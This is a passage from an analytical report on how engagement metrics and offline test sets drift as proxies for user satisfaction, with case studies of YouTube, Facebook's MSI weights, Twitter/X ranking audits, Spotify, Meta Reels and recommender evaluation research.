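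Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the idea with a biased coin, and their formulas also fit a ranking. Suppose a site has two kinds of video and, without any influence from the ranking, viewers click on kind A 70% of the time and kind B 30% of the time. For every 10 percentage points by which the predicted click rate for A exceeds 50%, more prominent display adds 2 points to A's actual rate. For every 10 points by which the predicted rate for B falls below 50%, less prominent display takes 2 points off B's actual rate.

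A model trained on the original data predicts 70% for A. Once the site uses it, the actual rate becomes 74%. Retraining on the new data gives a prediction of 74%, which produces a rate of 74.8%, and further rounds approach 75%. At 75%, the prediction matches the actual rate, so retraining returns the same model. A model like this, which best fits the data its own use produces, is called a stable point.

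At the stable point, the click predictions are accurate on average, but the click rate for A is 5 points higher than viewers' original preference for it. Accurate click predictions are therefore not evidence that clicks still measure taste. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the data are always consistent with the model. Because clicks depend on the ranking, offline tests that reuse logged clicks are also biased.

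A stable point may not have the lowest possible prediction error either. In this example, predicting 83.3% for A would push the actual rate to 76.7%. The prediction would be too high, but viewers' behaviour would be more uniform, and the average squared error would fall from 0.188 to 0.183. A model can therefore score better by making viewers easier to predict, which may not benefit them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning what people want.

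Retraining does not always reach a stable point, but Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* adds that a stable point can be arbitrarily far from the lowest achievable error. According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), one can always efficiently find well-calibrated predictions that shape outcomes, but they are not always desirable.

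Experiments show that an item's popularity can make it more popular. In Music Lab, an online experiment by Salganik, Dodds and Watts, visitors listened to unknown songs and could download them. Some saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. Ciampaglia, Nematzadeh and colleagues review the results in *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality* (2018) and report that total consumption was a reliable proxy for quality only when visitors did not see the counts. Salganik and Watts later showed visitors false counts, which weakened the relation between a song's appeal and its popularity and reduced total downloads, according to *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021). The same paper mentions a version of the experiment, in a supervised computer lab, that found no effect of social influence.

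In *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the behaviour of Music Lab's 14,000 users and split each download into two decisions, whether to sample a song and whether to then download it. Social influence affected only the decision to sample. Downloads per listen would therefore have been a better measure of appeal than total downloads, at least in a market where people try songs before choosing them.

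Users may also resist a false signal. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes an experiment in which Muchnik and colleagues randomly gave more than 100,000 comments on a discussion site an artificial positive vote, an artificial negative vote or neither. Comments given a positive vote attracted more positive votes. Comments given a negative vote attracted further negative votes but even more positive ones, so the artificial vote caused no lasting net harm.

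### Simulated feedback loops

Researchers rarely have access to a platform's data for long enough to watch a recommender train on behaviour it has influenced, so many simulate the process. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, started from the purchases of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening records of 366 users of the music service Last.fm. They simulated two years of further choices with eight different recommenders, each retrained every month.

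Each time a simulated user chose an item, they followed a recommendation with a fixed probability, the adoption rate, which ranged from 0 to 1. Otherwise they chose from a set made up of 40% generally popular items, 40% the user's past favourites and 20% unfamiliar items. The researchers measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all items sell equally and close to 1 when a few items account for nearly all sales.

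On the Amazon data, more reliance on recommendations generally concentrated sales on fewer items. With one recommender, the coefficient rose from 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations to 0.95 when everybody always did. With three of the eight recommenders, the average overlap between two customers' purchases more than doubled. The Last.fm results changed much less, and the extra plays of the most popular items came mainly from people who already listened to them.

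At the end of the two years, individual Last.fm users who relied more on recommendations had spread their listening more evenly than those who relied on them less. But within each simulation, individual consumption became less even over time. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the apparent gain in individual diversity is an illusion created by comparing only end results.

That conclusion is better supported than the claim that recommenders cause the narrowing. Individual consumption narrowed at every adoption rate tested, including zero, at which no user follows a recommendation. Some of the narrowing may therefore come from the assumption that users often choose from their own past favourites.

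The simulations also do not show whether purchases or plays became worse measures of satisfaction, because they contain no independent measure of it. They also include an item's popularity in the formula for how much users want it. A user who buys the same coffee every month may like it or may be caught in a feedback loop.

### Users who click with the algorithm in mind

Users know that a recommender learns from their behaviour, and some adjust what they do accordingly. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* with a custom music player. They recruited 750 people and analysed data from 657. Each participant had two five-minute listening sessions. Before the second, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and gave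 the rest no such information. The player in fact chose all the songs at random.

Participants who believed that likes mattered to the algorithm rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who believed that listening time mattered. The songs came from the same pool, so the difference reflects these beliefs and not the quality of the music. If a platform's users came to believe that likes no longer counted, its like rate could fall by a similar proportion even if they were just as satisfied.

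The researchers also told half of the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end. These people gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than the others, skipped 3.0 more songs within five seconds, and listened to each song for less time. They seem to have used quick skips to teach the algorithm, although on a dashboard those skips would suggest poor recommendations.

Participants may partly have done what they thought the researchers wanted. Cen and colleagues point out that those told about listening time gave 3.0 fewer ratings than those told nothing, although their instructions did not mention ratings. The results for listening time were weaker. Participants' beliefs about the algorithm did not significantly change average listening time, and there was only suggestive evidence that they changed how much it varied between songs.

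Nearly half of the participants said they behave strategically on real platforms. Some said they ignore content they like to avoid getting too much of it later, so a missing click can indicate interest. But strategic behaviour does not always make a metric less informative. A person who carefully rates every song tells the platform more than one who never rates any. The main problem is that the meaning of a rating depends on what users believe, and those beliefs can change when a company announces a new algorithm or a rumour spreads.

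### Producers and search spam

Producers have a stronger incentive than users because a higher rank earns them money. Many product-review sites earn commissions through affiliate links, which send readers to a shop. A site can invest in better product tests or in search engine optimisation, which means designing pages to rank higher.

In *Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024), Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues monitored 7,392 searches such as "best headphones" from August 2022 to September 2023. About every two weeks for most of that time, they collected the top 20 results from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which shows Google's results. Affiliate links appeared on 29% of the pages from Startpage, 42% from Bing and 41% from DuckDuckGo. They appeared on 18% of the pages returned by a simple research search engine that matches words in documents, and on only 2.35% of pages in a large web collection.

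Higher positions also had more affiliate links on average. The correlation between position and the average number of links was −0.99, but it is based on averages over many pages, so it is a poor guide to any single page. It also does not prove that search engines reward affiliate links, because someone who searches for the "best headphones" wants reviews, and reviews often contain such links.

The changes over time are better evidence of a contest. Spam sites often disappeared after Google updated its ranking, and the number of affiliate links then slowly rose again until the next update. Bing's most link-heavy pages improved most, with the 95th percentile of links per page falling by almost 70% between February and August 2023. Google's results also contained somewhat less affiliate spam at the end of the study than at the start. Bevendorff and colleagues conclude that updates help, but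 mostly for a short time.

They also found that pages from all the search engines used a less varied vocabulary over the year, which they interpreted as a sign of declining quality. But longer texts repeat more words, so the measure can also reflect length, and the researchers did not ask searchers whether the pages were useful. The study therefore shows that producers and search engines keep responding to each other, but not how much the link between relevance and satisfaction has weakened. Reviews are also an unusually commercial part of the web. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025), which crawled Google's results repeatedly, found that three core updates and two spam updates had little effect on the average quality of the websites shown, though it warns that averages may hide changes for particular queries.

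In the model of empty appeal, an update that detects worthless pages reduces Var(N), and producers then raise it again. AI has made this easier by lowering the cost of writing pages. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that in August 2026 about one in four crawlable pages contained text that AI had written or edited. Many of these pages may be useful, and the estimate does not show how they rank.

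### Can a proxy survive moderate pressure?

Imperfect proxies do not always fail when companies use them. Popularity, for example, can help good items rise. Ciampaglia and colleagues simulated a market of 1,000 items whose quality ranged from 0 to 1. For each choice, a user relied on popularity with a certain probability and otherwise judged quality directly. The chosen items had an average quality of 0.67 when users relied only on quality and 0.50 when they relied only on popularity, which is no better than chance.

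In between, the result depended on how far down the popularity ranking users looked. When an item's chance of selection was roughly proportional to 1 divided by its rank, average quality was highest if users relied on popularity about 30% of the time, because they benefited from other people's judgments without greatly amplifying early luck. When users looked much further down the list, or only at the very top, popularity generally reduced average quality. Popularity improved users' choices only in a narrow range of conditions, but the ranking by popularity stayed close to the ranking by quality over a much wider range. This supports using popularity to compare items even where it does not improve users' choices.

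Other simulations give better results but require more information. In *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2015), social influence leads the market to the best product if the site ranks products by quality. A site that could rank by quality would not need popularity as a proxy for it.

The model of empty appeal also supports the objection to some extent. Suppose a platform selects items one standard deviation above average while Var(N) is 1, so their expected value is 0.71. It then starts selecting items two standard deviations above average. If producers do not react, expected value doubles to 1.41. If they react by raising Var(N) to 3, expected value is 1.0, which is below 1.41 but still above the original 0.71. Stricter selection is worse than the original policy only if Var(N) rises above 7.

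This calculation assumes that producers can add appeal without neglecting value. If they divert effort from their products and average value falls by half a unit, the selected item is worth 0.5, and the platform would have done better with the milder policy. Bevendorff and colleagues write that affiliates divert effort in this way, optimising rankings instead of investing in good reviews.

Whether a proxy stays valid therefore depends largely on the easiest way to raise it. A publisher can raise clicks in a minute by rewriting a headline, but no single publisher can do much to make people return to a search engine more often. This makes sessions per user harder for publishers to manipulate, although the search engine itself could still inflate it with reminders.

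## What happened when platforms optimised engagement

Several large platforms have replaced or reweighted the metric behind their recommendations because it promoted things they did not want. Company statements, leaked documents and outside audits record what each platform aimed for and what it got. Some of the metrics were probably poor guides to value from the start, so not all of these cases are drift.

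### YouTube: views, watch time and surveys

YouTube says its recommender should help people find videos they want to watch and that give them value. The first version, begun in 2008, ranked videos by popularity and showed everyone the same "Trending" page. Until 2012, YouTube designed its search results and suggestions to produce views, which rewarded videos that attracted clicks. A 2012 YouTube statement mentions cleavage in thumbnails as one way to get those clicks. A 2021 YouTube account describes a viewer who wants highlights of a Wimbledon match and clicks on one video after another of fans talking about it before finding any tennis. Each unwanted video the viewer clicks on adds a view, much as Bing's ranking bug added queries.

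In 2012 YouTube began to favour videos that increased the total time people spent on the site, including time spent on the videos they watched next. Views immediately fell by 20%, while total viewing time rose. If both changes followed the same launch, the average view became at least 25% longer (1 / 0.8 = 1.25). YouTube took longer viewing as a sign that people were happier, and said it also brought in more revenue for creators. But the ranking was built to raise watch time, so the increase did not test whether viewers were happier. Some creators had already begun to shorten their videos so that viewers would finish a larger share, while others lengthened theirs to collect more minutes. YouTube warned both groups that this might backfire.

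YouTube's engineers realised that people can watch for hours and regret it. Cristos Goodrow, who worked on the recommender, gives the example of staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. He and a colleague told Arab News they wanted to prevent the bad feelings that can follow hours of uninspired programmes. YouTube therefore began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and it counts time as "valued watchtime" only if the rating is four or five. Few people answer, so a model predicts the ratings everyone else would have given. YouTube checks these predictions against survey answers kept out of the training data, but it has not published the results, and the check covers only people who answer surveys.

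High ratings are not always enough either. A viewer may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, so human evaluators also judge the quality of information, and YouTube demotes videos that come close to breaking its rules. When it demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months compared with having no limits. Ranking for watch time had apparently failed to maximise even watch time, though YouTube doesn't describe how it made the comparison. YouTube now names long-term viewer satisfaction as one of its recommender's two goals, but outsiders cannot tell how much weight the recommender gives it. The company would not tell Fortune (2019) whether it had abandoned watch time.

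These statements do not establish drift, because YouTube has never published measurements from two dates of how closely clicks or watch time tracked satisfaction. People could always click on misleading titles or regret the time they spent watching, which suggests that both links were weak from the start. The link between clicks and satisfaction probably also weakened as creators learned which thumbnails attracted clicks, but nobody has shown by how much.

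### Facebook: meaningful social interactions

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its News Feed, the ranked list of posts people see when they open the site, would favour posts that start conversations. Mosseri (2018) presented the change in *Bringing People Closer Together* as a way to help people interact with those they care about. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the change would improve users' well-being and that he expected them to spend less time on the site.

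Documents that the former employee Frances Haugen later disclosed show that Facebook also wanted to revive activity on the platform. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), in the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and that staff feared people might eventually stop using Facebook. The new metric, called meaningful social interactions (MSI), could therefore achieve this aim even if it didn't measure whether interactions were meaningful.

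Facebook's meaningful social interactions (MSI) metric gave each type of interaction a number of points. CNN's Metz took the point values in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* from an internal note of December 2017. Hagey and Horwitz report different values for replies to event invitations.

| Interaction | Points, first half of 2018 |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
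| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Facebook then multiplied the points by a figure for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A comment counted as significant if it had at least five different words, even if it was an insult. Four significant comments between strangers earned 4 × 30 × 0.3 = 36 points, as many as 36 likes at full weight.

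Staff built the first version in just over a month. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful, and learned that who was interacting mattered more than how. Many respondents placed little value on reshares of their posts. Staff also gave some posts extra likes or comments and used the results to predict how many new posts people would write. The weights therefore reflected what kept people posting as well as what they found meaningful. Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the non-profit Data & Society, pointed out to Metz that the note did not mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. A Facebook spokeswoman replied that a significant amount of research had led to MSI and that the company had run three tests before launch.

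In tests in August 2018, MSI slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of daily users. It was "beneficial for most metrics", including revenue, according to an internal note from 2019. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on Facebook fell, but the note described by Metz lists time in the News Feed among the gains. People also found posts from close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances.

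Producers changed what they posted. A Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents earned the most engagement. These are the parties' own accounts, and a party may prefer to blame an algorithm for its negative campaigning. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages, but the count starts with the Catalan clashes of autumn 2017, before the new ranking, so it is weak evidence of MSI's effect.

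The first internal sign of trouble came in the summer of 2018, when repeated surveys found that many users thought their feeds had become worse. That autumn the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed complained that MSI rewarded divisive posts. BuzzFeed had lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of the year, so it was not a neutral critic, but Facebook's analysts then found that links to BuzzFeed and other popular publishers got more clicks when the comments were more negative. Controversial topics may attract both clicks and angry comments, so this correlation does not prove that negative comments cause clicks, but it does show that counting comments does not separate friendly exchanges from quarrels.

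### How Facebook changed the weights

The best-documented correction is Facebook's change to the weight of the "angry" emoji. In 2017 Facebook counted every reaction emoji as five likes. Staff warned early on that this could bring users a "higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content", according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*. Zuckerberg had suggested that people use the angry reaction to show dislike, but it led the algorithm to show similar posts more often. The *Washington Post* article *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that Facebook cut the weight of every reaction to 4 likes in 2018 and to 1.5 in 2020. In September 2020 it cut "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to 2.

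Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticised the *Post* for emphasising anger, since the original weight applied to all the new reactions. The totals partly support this objection. People pressed "angry" 429 million times a week and "like" 63 billion times, according to a 2020 document. Even at five points each, the angry reactions would add about 2.1 billion points, roughly 3% of what likes contributed. The problem was that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation, toxic political posts and low-quality news, as Facebook's data scientists found in 2019.

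After Facebook cut the angry reaction's weight to zero, users saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were just as active as before. Facebook changed other weights at about the same time. Until then, for example, a comment containing only a full stop had earned 15 points. The *Post* also mentions no control group, so the improvement may not be due to the angry reaction alone. The steady activity is still informative, because fear of losing engagement had delayed other fixes.

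One of these repairs concerned "downstream MSI", a boost for posts that the algorithm predicted people would share and comment on as they passed from user to user. In spring 2020, Facebook reduced the boost for political and health posts after early tests showed that this limited the spread of false content. When an employee proposed extending the change, Zuckerberg said he was open to tests but, by her account, would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook was thus judging a correction to MSI by its effect on MSI, so a correction that removed worthless comments from the count would be rejected even if users lost nothing.

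Facebook's penalties also failed on posts with very high scores. An average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist found that scores had no upper limit and that a few could reach a billion. Facebook often penalised a bad post by halving its score, which left a post with such a high score at the top of the feed.

Clegg (2021) replied for Facebook in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*. He denied that the company ignored inconvenient research, accused the newspaper of cherry-picking from leaked material, and argued that some proposed fixes would do more harm than good. He did not discuss the MSI weights. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of ranking, accepted that people will exploit any optimisation and said this was why Facebook had a team to limit the damage.

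### Was MSI weak from the start?

Part of MSI was a weak measure when Facebook adopted it. Facebook's own survey had found that people cared little about reshares, yet MSI gave a reshare 5 or 30 points. An angry reaction was also ambiguous from the start.

The change in what producers posted is better evidence of drift. The Polish party's posts went from half negative to 80% negative. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that each post attracts the same number of comments, and that readers value 60% of the comments under positive posts and 20% of those under negative ones. The share of all comments that readers value would then fall from 40% to 28%. MSI would give the same points before and after the shift, so the same score would imply less value.

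Evidence on Facebook's second aim also suggests change over time. After the gains of 2018, the ranking team concluded in early 2019 that optimising for MSI "was no longer an effective tactic for growing sessions". This may mean that comments no longer brought people back, which would be drift. It may also mean that the easiest gains had already been made, so further optimisation added little.

Other failures came from applying one formula everywhere. In Myanmar, people considered a "haha" reaction on a serious post insulting. In India, Facebook found in April 2018 that relying on MSI reduced the number of daily users on Android phones, and by the end of September it was combining MSI with more recommended video in 11 countries. If a metric means different things in different places, what it measures on average will change as the mix of users changes, although the differences between places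 are not themselves drift.

An employee's presentation from May 2018 suggests a slower kind of drift. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin) quotes the employee's argument that a good ranking hides dull posts, so accepting a friend request has almost no downside. "Friend" then comes to mean someone who might one day post something interesting. If so, a metric that gives extra points for interactions between friends gradually loses its meaning, even if nobody tries to manipulate it. This was the employee's argument, and some colleagues disagreed.

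### Twitter: what people engage with and what they want

Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweets, replies and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. The company's A/B tests had shown that people spent more time on Twitter with this ranking than with the newest tweets first. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the ranking also showed people what they said they wanted.

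In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person and hid them during the collection. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all these tweets in random order, including what emotions the author expressed, how the tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The comparison accounts for whom people chose to follow, which earlier studies of emotion and engagement often did not.

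The table gives the average difference between the engagement ranking and the newest-first list, in standard deviations. By a common convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Political tweets chosen by the algorithm were also more partisan (+0.24) and more hostile to the side their author opposed (+0.24). They left readers with a worse opinion of the opposing side (−0.17) and a slightly better opinion of their own (+0.08). Readers also felt a little happier after reading tweets the algorithm chose (+0.12), so it amplified positive feelings as well as anger.

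Across all tweets, people slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, so predicted engagement was still a weak guide to what they wanted. Among political tweets, however, they preferred the ones the algorithm had not chosen. A company that tracked only average satisfaction would have seen a small gain and missed the problem with political tweets.

The researchers then built a third list, ranked by stated preference. They scored each person's roughly twenty tweets as 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten with the highest scores. This list contained less anger, sadness and partisanship than the engagement ranking, and more happiness. But it achieved this mostly by removing tweets from the other political side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Readers' opinions of the two sides did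 not differ significantly between this list and the engagement ranking.

A ranking that gives people what they ask for may thus show them fewer opposing views. One variant broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, which greatly reduced hostile content without increasing the share from the reader's own side. Both versions had the advantage of using people's actual answers about each tweet, which a platform would have to predict. But they were limited to twenty tweets, about half of them from the engagement ranking, and polite tweets from the other side may have been rare.

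This audit cannot show drift because it measured only one moment. It may also understate the algorithm's long-run effect. If years of ranking have led people to write angrier tweets or follow angrier accounts, the newest-first list is angrier too. However, participants were younger than Twitter users in a national survey and more likely to be Democrats, and they answered questions about every tweet, which people don't normally do while scrolling.

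A newer audit suggests one cause of the mismatch. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in autumn 2024. They used a language model to label the values expressed in posts, such as caring or tradition, and compared these with the values each user professed. Posts from accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values that the algorithm amplified had a correlation of −0.15 with users' own (−0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans). A replication again found a negative correlation for Democrats (−0.20) but a slightly positive one for Republicans (0.04), so the mismatch is well supported only for Democrats.

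Replies may explain part of it. Posts that people liked or reposted tended to express their own values, with correlations from 0.22 to 0.41. For replies, the correlations were −0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans, probably because people often reply to object. X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Using a 2020 model of Twitter behaviour, Milli, Belli and Hardt also found replies to be weaker evidence of value than retweets. But Epstein and colleagues had only 961 labelled actions from 149 people. If 6.8% of those actions were replies, as in their data on engagement generally, the result for replies depends on about 65 of them. They say the explanation still needs a causal test.

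The two audits took place 19 months apart, but they do not show a trend, because one recorded which tweets people said they wanted and the other compared posts with people's general values.

### Spotify: more likes, same retention

A smaller case comes from the music service Spotify. Its long-term goal is often retention (users coming back), which takes months to measure. *When Proxy Metrics Break*, by Spotify data scientist Schultzberg, gives liked songs as an example of a faster proxy, since a person who likes a song probably intends to hear it again. But a team can raise likes by enlarging or animating the button. He writes that he has seen real experiments in which a team raised a proxy by 20% and later found that the long-term metric had barely moved.

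If likes rise by 20% and retention stays the same, retention per like falls by a sixth (100 / 120 = 0.83). This is drift in the strict sense, and the company's own design caused it. If better recommendations had produced the extra likes, the old relation between likes and retention might have held. Schultzberg advises designing for the long-term goal, using several proxies, and keeping 10% of users on the old version for some weeks after a launch.

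Schultzberg describes a clear mechanism but gives little evidence for it, assuming that likes were a good proxy to begin with and reporting no sample sizes or dates for the experiments. The page ends with an invitation to book a demonstration of Spotify's experimentation product, so the company has a commercial reason to say that careful experiments prevent mistakes.

### Facebook Reels: asking viewers about their interests

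The most detailed recent account from a platform is Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), which covers Facebook's short videos. Meta's stated target is viewers' "true interests", which it considers important for the product's long-term usefulness. Its older systems inferred interest from likes, shares and watch time. To check these inferences, Meta asked randomly chosen viewers how well the video they had just seen matched their interests, and weighted the answers to correct for people who did not respond. It then trained a small model to predict the answers.

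| | Older rules | Survey-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: share of all verdicts that were right | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Precision: share of predicted matches that were real | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall: share of real matches found | 45.4% | 66.1% |

These figures imply that about 39% of the surveyed videos were real matches, and both columns give nearly the same share. Choosing videos at random would therefore have given a precision of about 39%, only 9 points below the older rules. Calling every video a mismatch would have been right about 61% of the time, a higher accuracy than the older rules had.

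Engagement was still useful. The new model's inputs include the main ranking system's predictions of engagement, along with some new features. Much of the missing information may already have been in people's behaviour, but Meta needed survey answers to interpret it.

Meta added the new score to its ranking as a modest boost or penalty. In an A/B test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Retention also improved, but Meta does not report by how much or how long the test ran. The better ratings are partly to be expected, because the model was trained on the same kind of question. They also do not show that content matching a person's interests is worth their time, since someone can be deeply interested in a subject and still wish to spend less time on it.

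When Meta compared the older rules with viewers' answers, it found a weak link between the rules and interest. Meta reported no earlier comparison, so the link may have been equally weak when it introduced the rules.

### How often, and compared with what

These cases do not show how often engagement metrics fail. Facebook's internal debates became public because an employee disclosed them and newspapers considered them important. YouTube and Meta chose to describe problems they report making progress on. When a proxy works for ten years, nobody leaks documents or writes a blog post about it. Estimating a failure rate would require a list of metrics or experiments chosen without knowing how they turned out.

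They also don't show what would have happened under another metric. Facebook's activity was already falling before MSI, and some publishers might have turned to outrage under any ranking that rewarded popularity. Showing the newest posts first is not clearly better than ranking them. The 2018 presentation quoted by Cameron and colleagues reported that usage dropped immediately wherever Facebook switched ranking off, and that people preferred ranked feeds.

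Experiments can answer part of this question. Milli and colleagues cite one on Facebook and Instagram in which the ranking algorithms had no significant effect on users' hostility towards political opponents over up to three months, and one on Twitter in which showing hostile posts lower down did not reduce liking and sharing. Northwestern University (2026) describes a two-month experiment that compared an engagement ranking, a newest-first feed and a feed that gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post very often. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic content without reducing people's enjoyment of the platform.

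Experiments of this kind change what a limited group of readers sees, while producers keep writing for the ordinary ranking. They cannot detect the kind of effect the Polish party described, because a party that makes its posts more negative does so for readers in every group. To measure it, a platform would have to change the ranking for a whole country and compare what people post there with posts elsewhere. Facebook did vary its ranking by country, but it picked countries where it already saw a problem, such as the 11 where it mixed MSI with video, so a simple comparison with other countries would be misleading.

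## Keeping offline test sets and relevance labels current

A fixed set of queries, documents and labels does not change in response to publishers or users, so offline tests avoid some of the trouble that platforms had with engagement. But the set becomes outdated as web pages and people's questions change. The French search engine Qwant supplied monthly snapshots of web pages to LongEval, which tests search systems at successive dates, and the further apart two snapshots are, the fewer documents they share. A page that answered a query well in 2022 may also be out of date a year later, so a score on an old set measures how well a system would have served people in the past.

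Old labels also favour old systems. Assessors cannot read millions of documents, so the organisers of test collections use pooling, in which assessors label only the top results from the systems available at the time. Evaluators usually count every other document as irrelevant.

Suppose the pool for one query holds document A with label 3, B with label 2 and C with label 0. The old system returns A, B, C. A new system returns X, A, B, where X is an excellent page that none of the pooled systems found. The table shows each system's nDCG before and after an assessor gives X a label of 3.

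| | X has no label | X has label 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Old system (A, B, C) | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| New system (X, A, B) | 0.68 | 1.00 |

With the old labels, a team would reject the better system. Scoring only the labelled documents would give both systems 1.00, which removes the penalty for returning X but gives no credit for finding it. A team can detect this problem by comparing the share of unlabelled documents in each system's top ten results. If it is 2% for the old system and 30% for the new one, the comparison is not fair.

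Recommender logs have the same gap. Researchers hide some of the items a user chose and check whether an algorithm ranks them highly, but the user could choose only from what an earlier ranking displayed. One LongEval team took advantage of this in the task on scientific articles, where the labels came from clicks on CORE, a search engine for open-access research. The team reasoned that most articles labelled relevant would already be near the top of CORE's own results, so it reordered the top 25. Its entries scored highest on the first test date.

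Statisticians can correct for unequal exposure by giving more weight to clicks on items that the old system seldom displayed. If it displayed an item to one user in ten, each click counts ten times. This correction doesn't work for items that the system never displayed, because they have no clicks to weight. Said, Pera and Ekstrand (2025) make this point in *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong*, and add that asking users or experts directly could fill the gap but would be hard at scale.

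### How often the best algorithm changes

Most recommender papers report one score per algorithm for a whole dataset. In *Time-dependent Evaluation of Recommender Systems*, Scheidt and Beel (2021) measured how these scores change over time. They divided ten datasets from MovieLens, Netflix, Amazon and Yelp, each with 100,000 to 51 million dated ratings, into monthly or yearly steps. At each step, they took all the ratings up to that point, retrained six common algorithms from scratch and tested them on the last 20% of each user's ratings.

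Performance changed over time on nine of the ten datasets and, by their count, the order of the algorithms changed on six. Their detailed results show that the order by nDCG changed at least once on nine datasets, so the count of six seems to include only those with three or more changes. The algorithm with the best nDCG changed on only two datasets, while the one with the lowest error in predicted ratings changed on six.

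A single score was therefore fairly reliable for identifying the algorithm with the best ranking, but unreliable for judging how good that ranking was. On Amazon's toy ratings, nDCG ranged from 0.02 to 0.09 across the algorithms in the first year and from 0.001 to 0.01 in 2014. Part of that fall may be due to a larger catalogue, which makes the right toy harder to pick out. The order of the algorithms kept changing until the tenth year, then stayed the same for the last five. On Netflix, it settled after three steps.

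In *A Replication & Reproduction of "Time-dependent Evaluation of Recommender Systems"* (2025), Kühn and Wunderlich, two students at the University of Siegen, reran the experiments on three of the original datasets and added five new datasets and three more algorithms. The ranking of algorithms by nDCG changed at some point on all five new datasets, and the best algorithm changed on two of them, beauty products and magazine subscriptions. Across the ten original and five new datasets, the best algorithm changed on four.

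The replication gives less support to the idea that large datasets are steadier. The order was very unstable on 90,000 magazine ratings and fairly stable on 100,000 clothing ratings. But this is a weak test, because none of the new datasets reached a million ratings. On Amazon's video ratings, the students counted 18 changes of order, compared with five in the original study. However, the file they downloaded contained 584,000 ratings, while the original paper reports 135,000.

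### Tests that use the future

Both studies hold out the end of each user's history, so a model tested on what one person rated in 2005 may have learned from what other people rated in 2008. Sun (2023), in *Take a Fresh Look at Recommender Systems from an Evaluation Standpoint*, calls this flaw data leakage. Of 88 papers from the main recommender conference between 2020 and 2022, Sun found that 30 split their data at random and 22 held out each user's last interactions, so 59% ignored the order of events across users.

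Such splits also weaken the simplest baseline for a new algorithm, a list of the most popular items. Real bestseller lists cover the past hour or week, but a researcher who ignores dates has to count popularity over the whole dataset, which may span ten years. Sun cites a study in which counting popularity over a recent period, as real lists do, raised this baseline's performance on MovieLens by at least 70%.

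How quickly data become outdated depends on the subject. In *Are We Forgetting Something?*, Verachtert, Michiels and Goethals (2022) tuned how much recent history each recommendation algorithm learned from. For a standard method that recommends items similar to those a user has viewed, the best window was two to five hours on two news sites and between 10 and 99 days on three shopping sites. Tuning the window also changed how the algorithms ranked against each other. These figures concern training data, but a year-old test set should cause more trouble for a news site than for a cosmetics shop.

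Said and colleagues argue that recommender researchers have known about such errors for years and keep repeating them. Their title refers to a 2011 blog post that made the same complaint. In a review they cite, nearly half of the papers from 2017 to 2022 used a single dataset. They also cite tests in which different software packages gave significantly different results for the same algorithm. Most studies report a single run without a margin of error, although in some cases the choice of software defaults affects the results more than the claimed improvement does.

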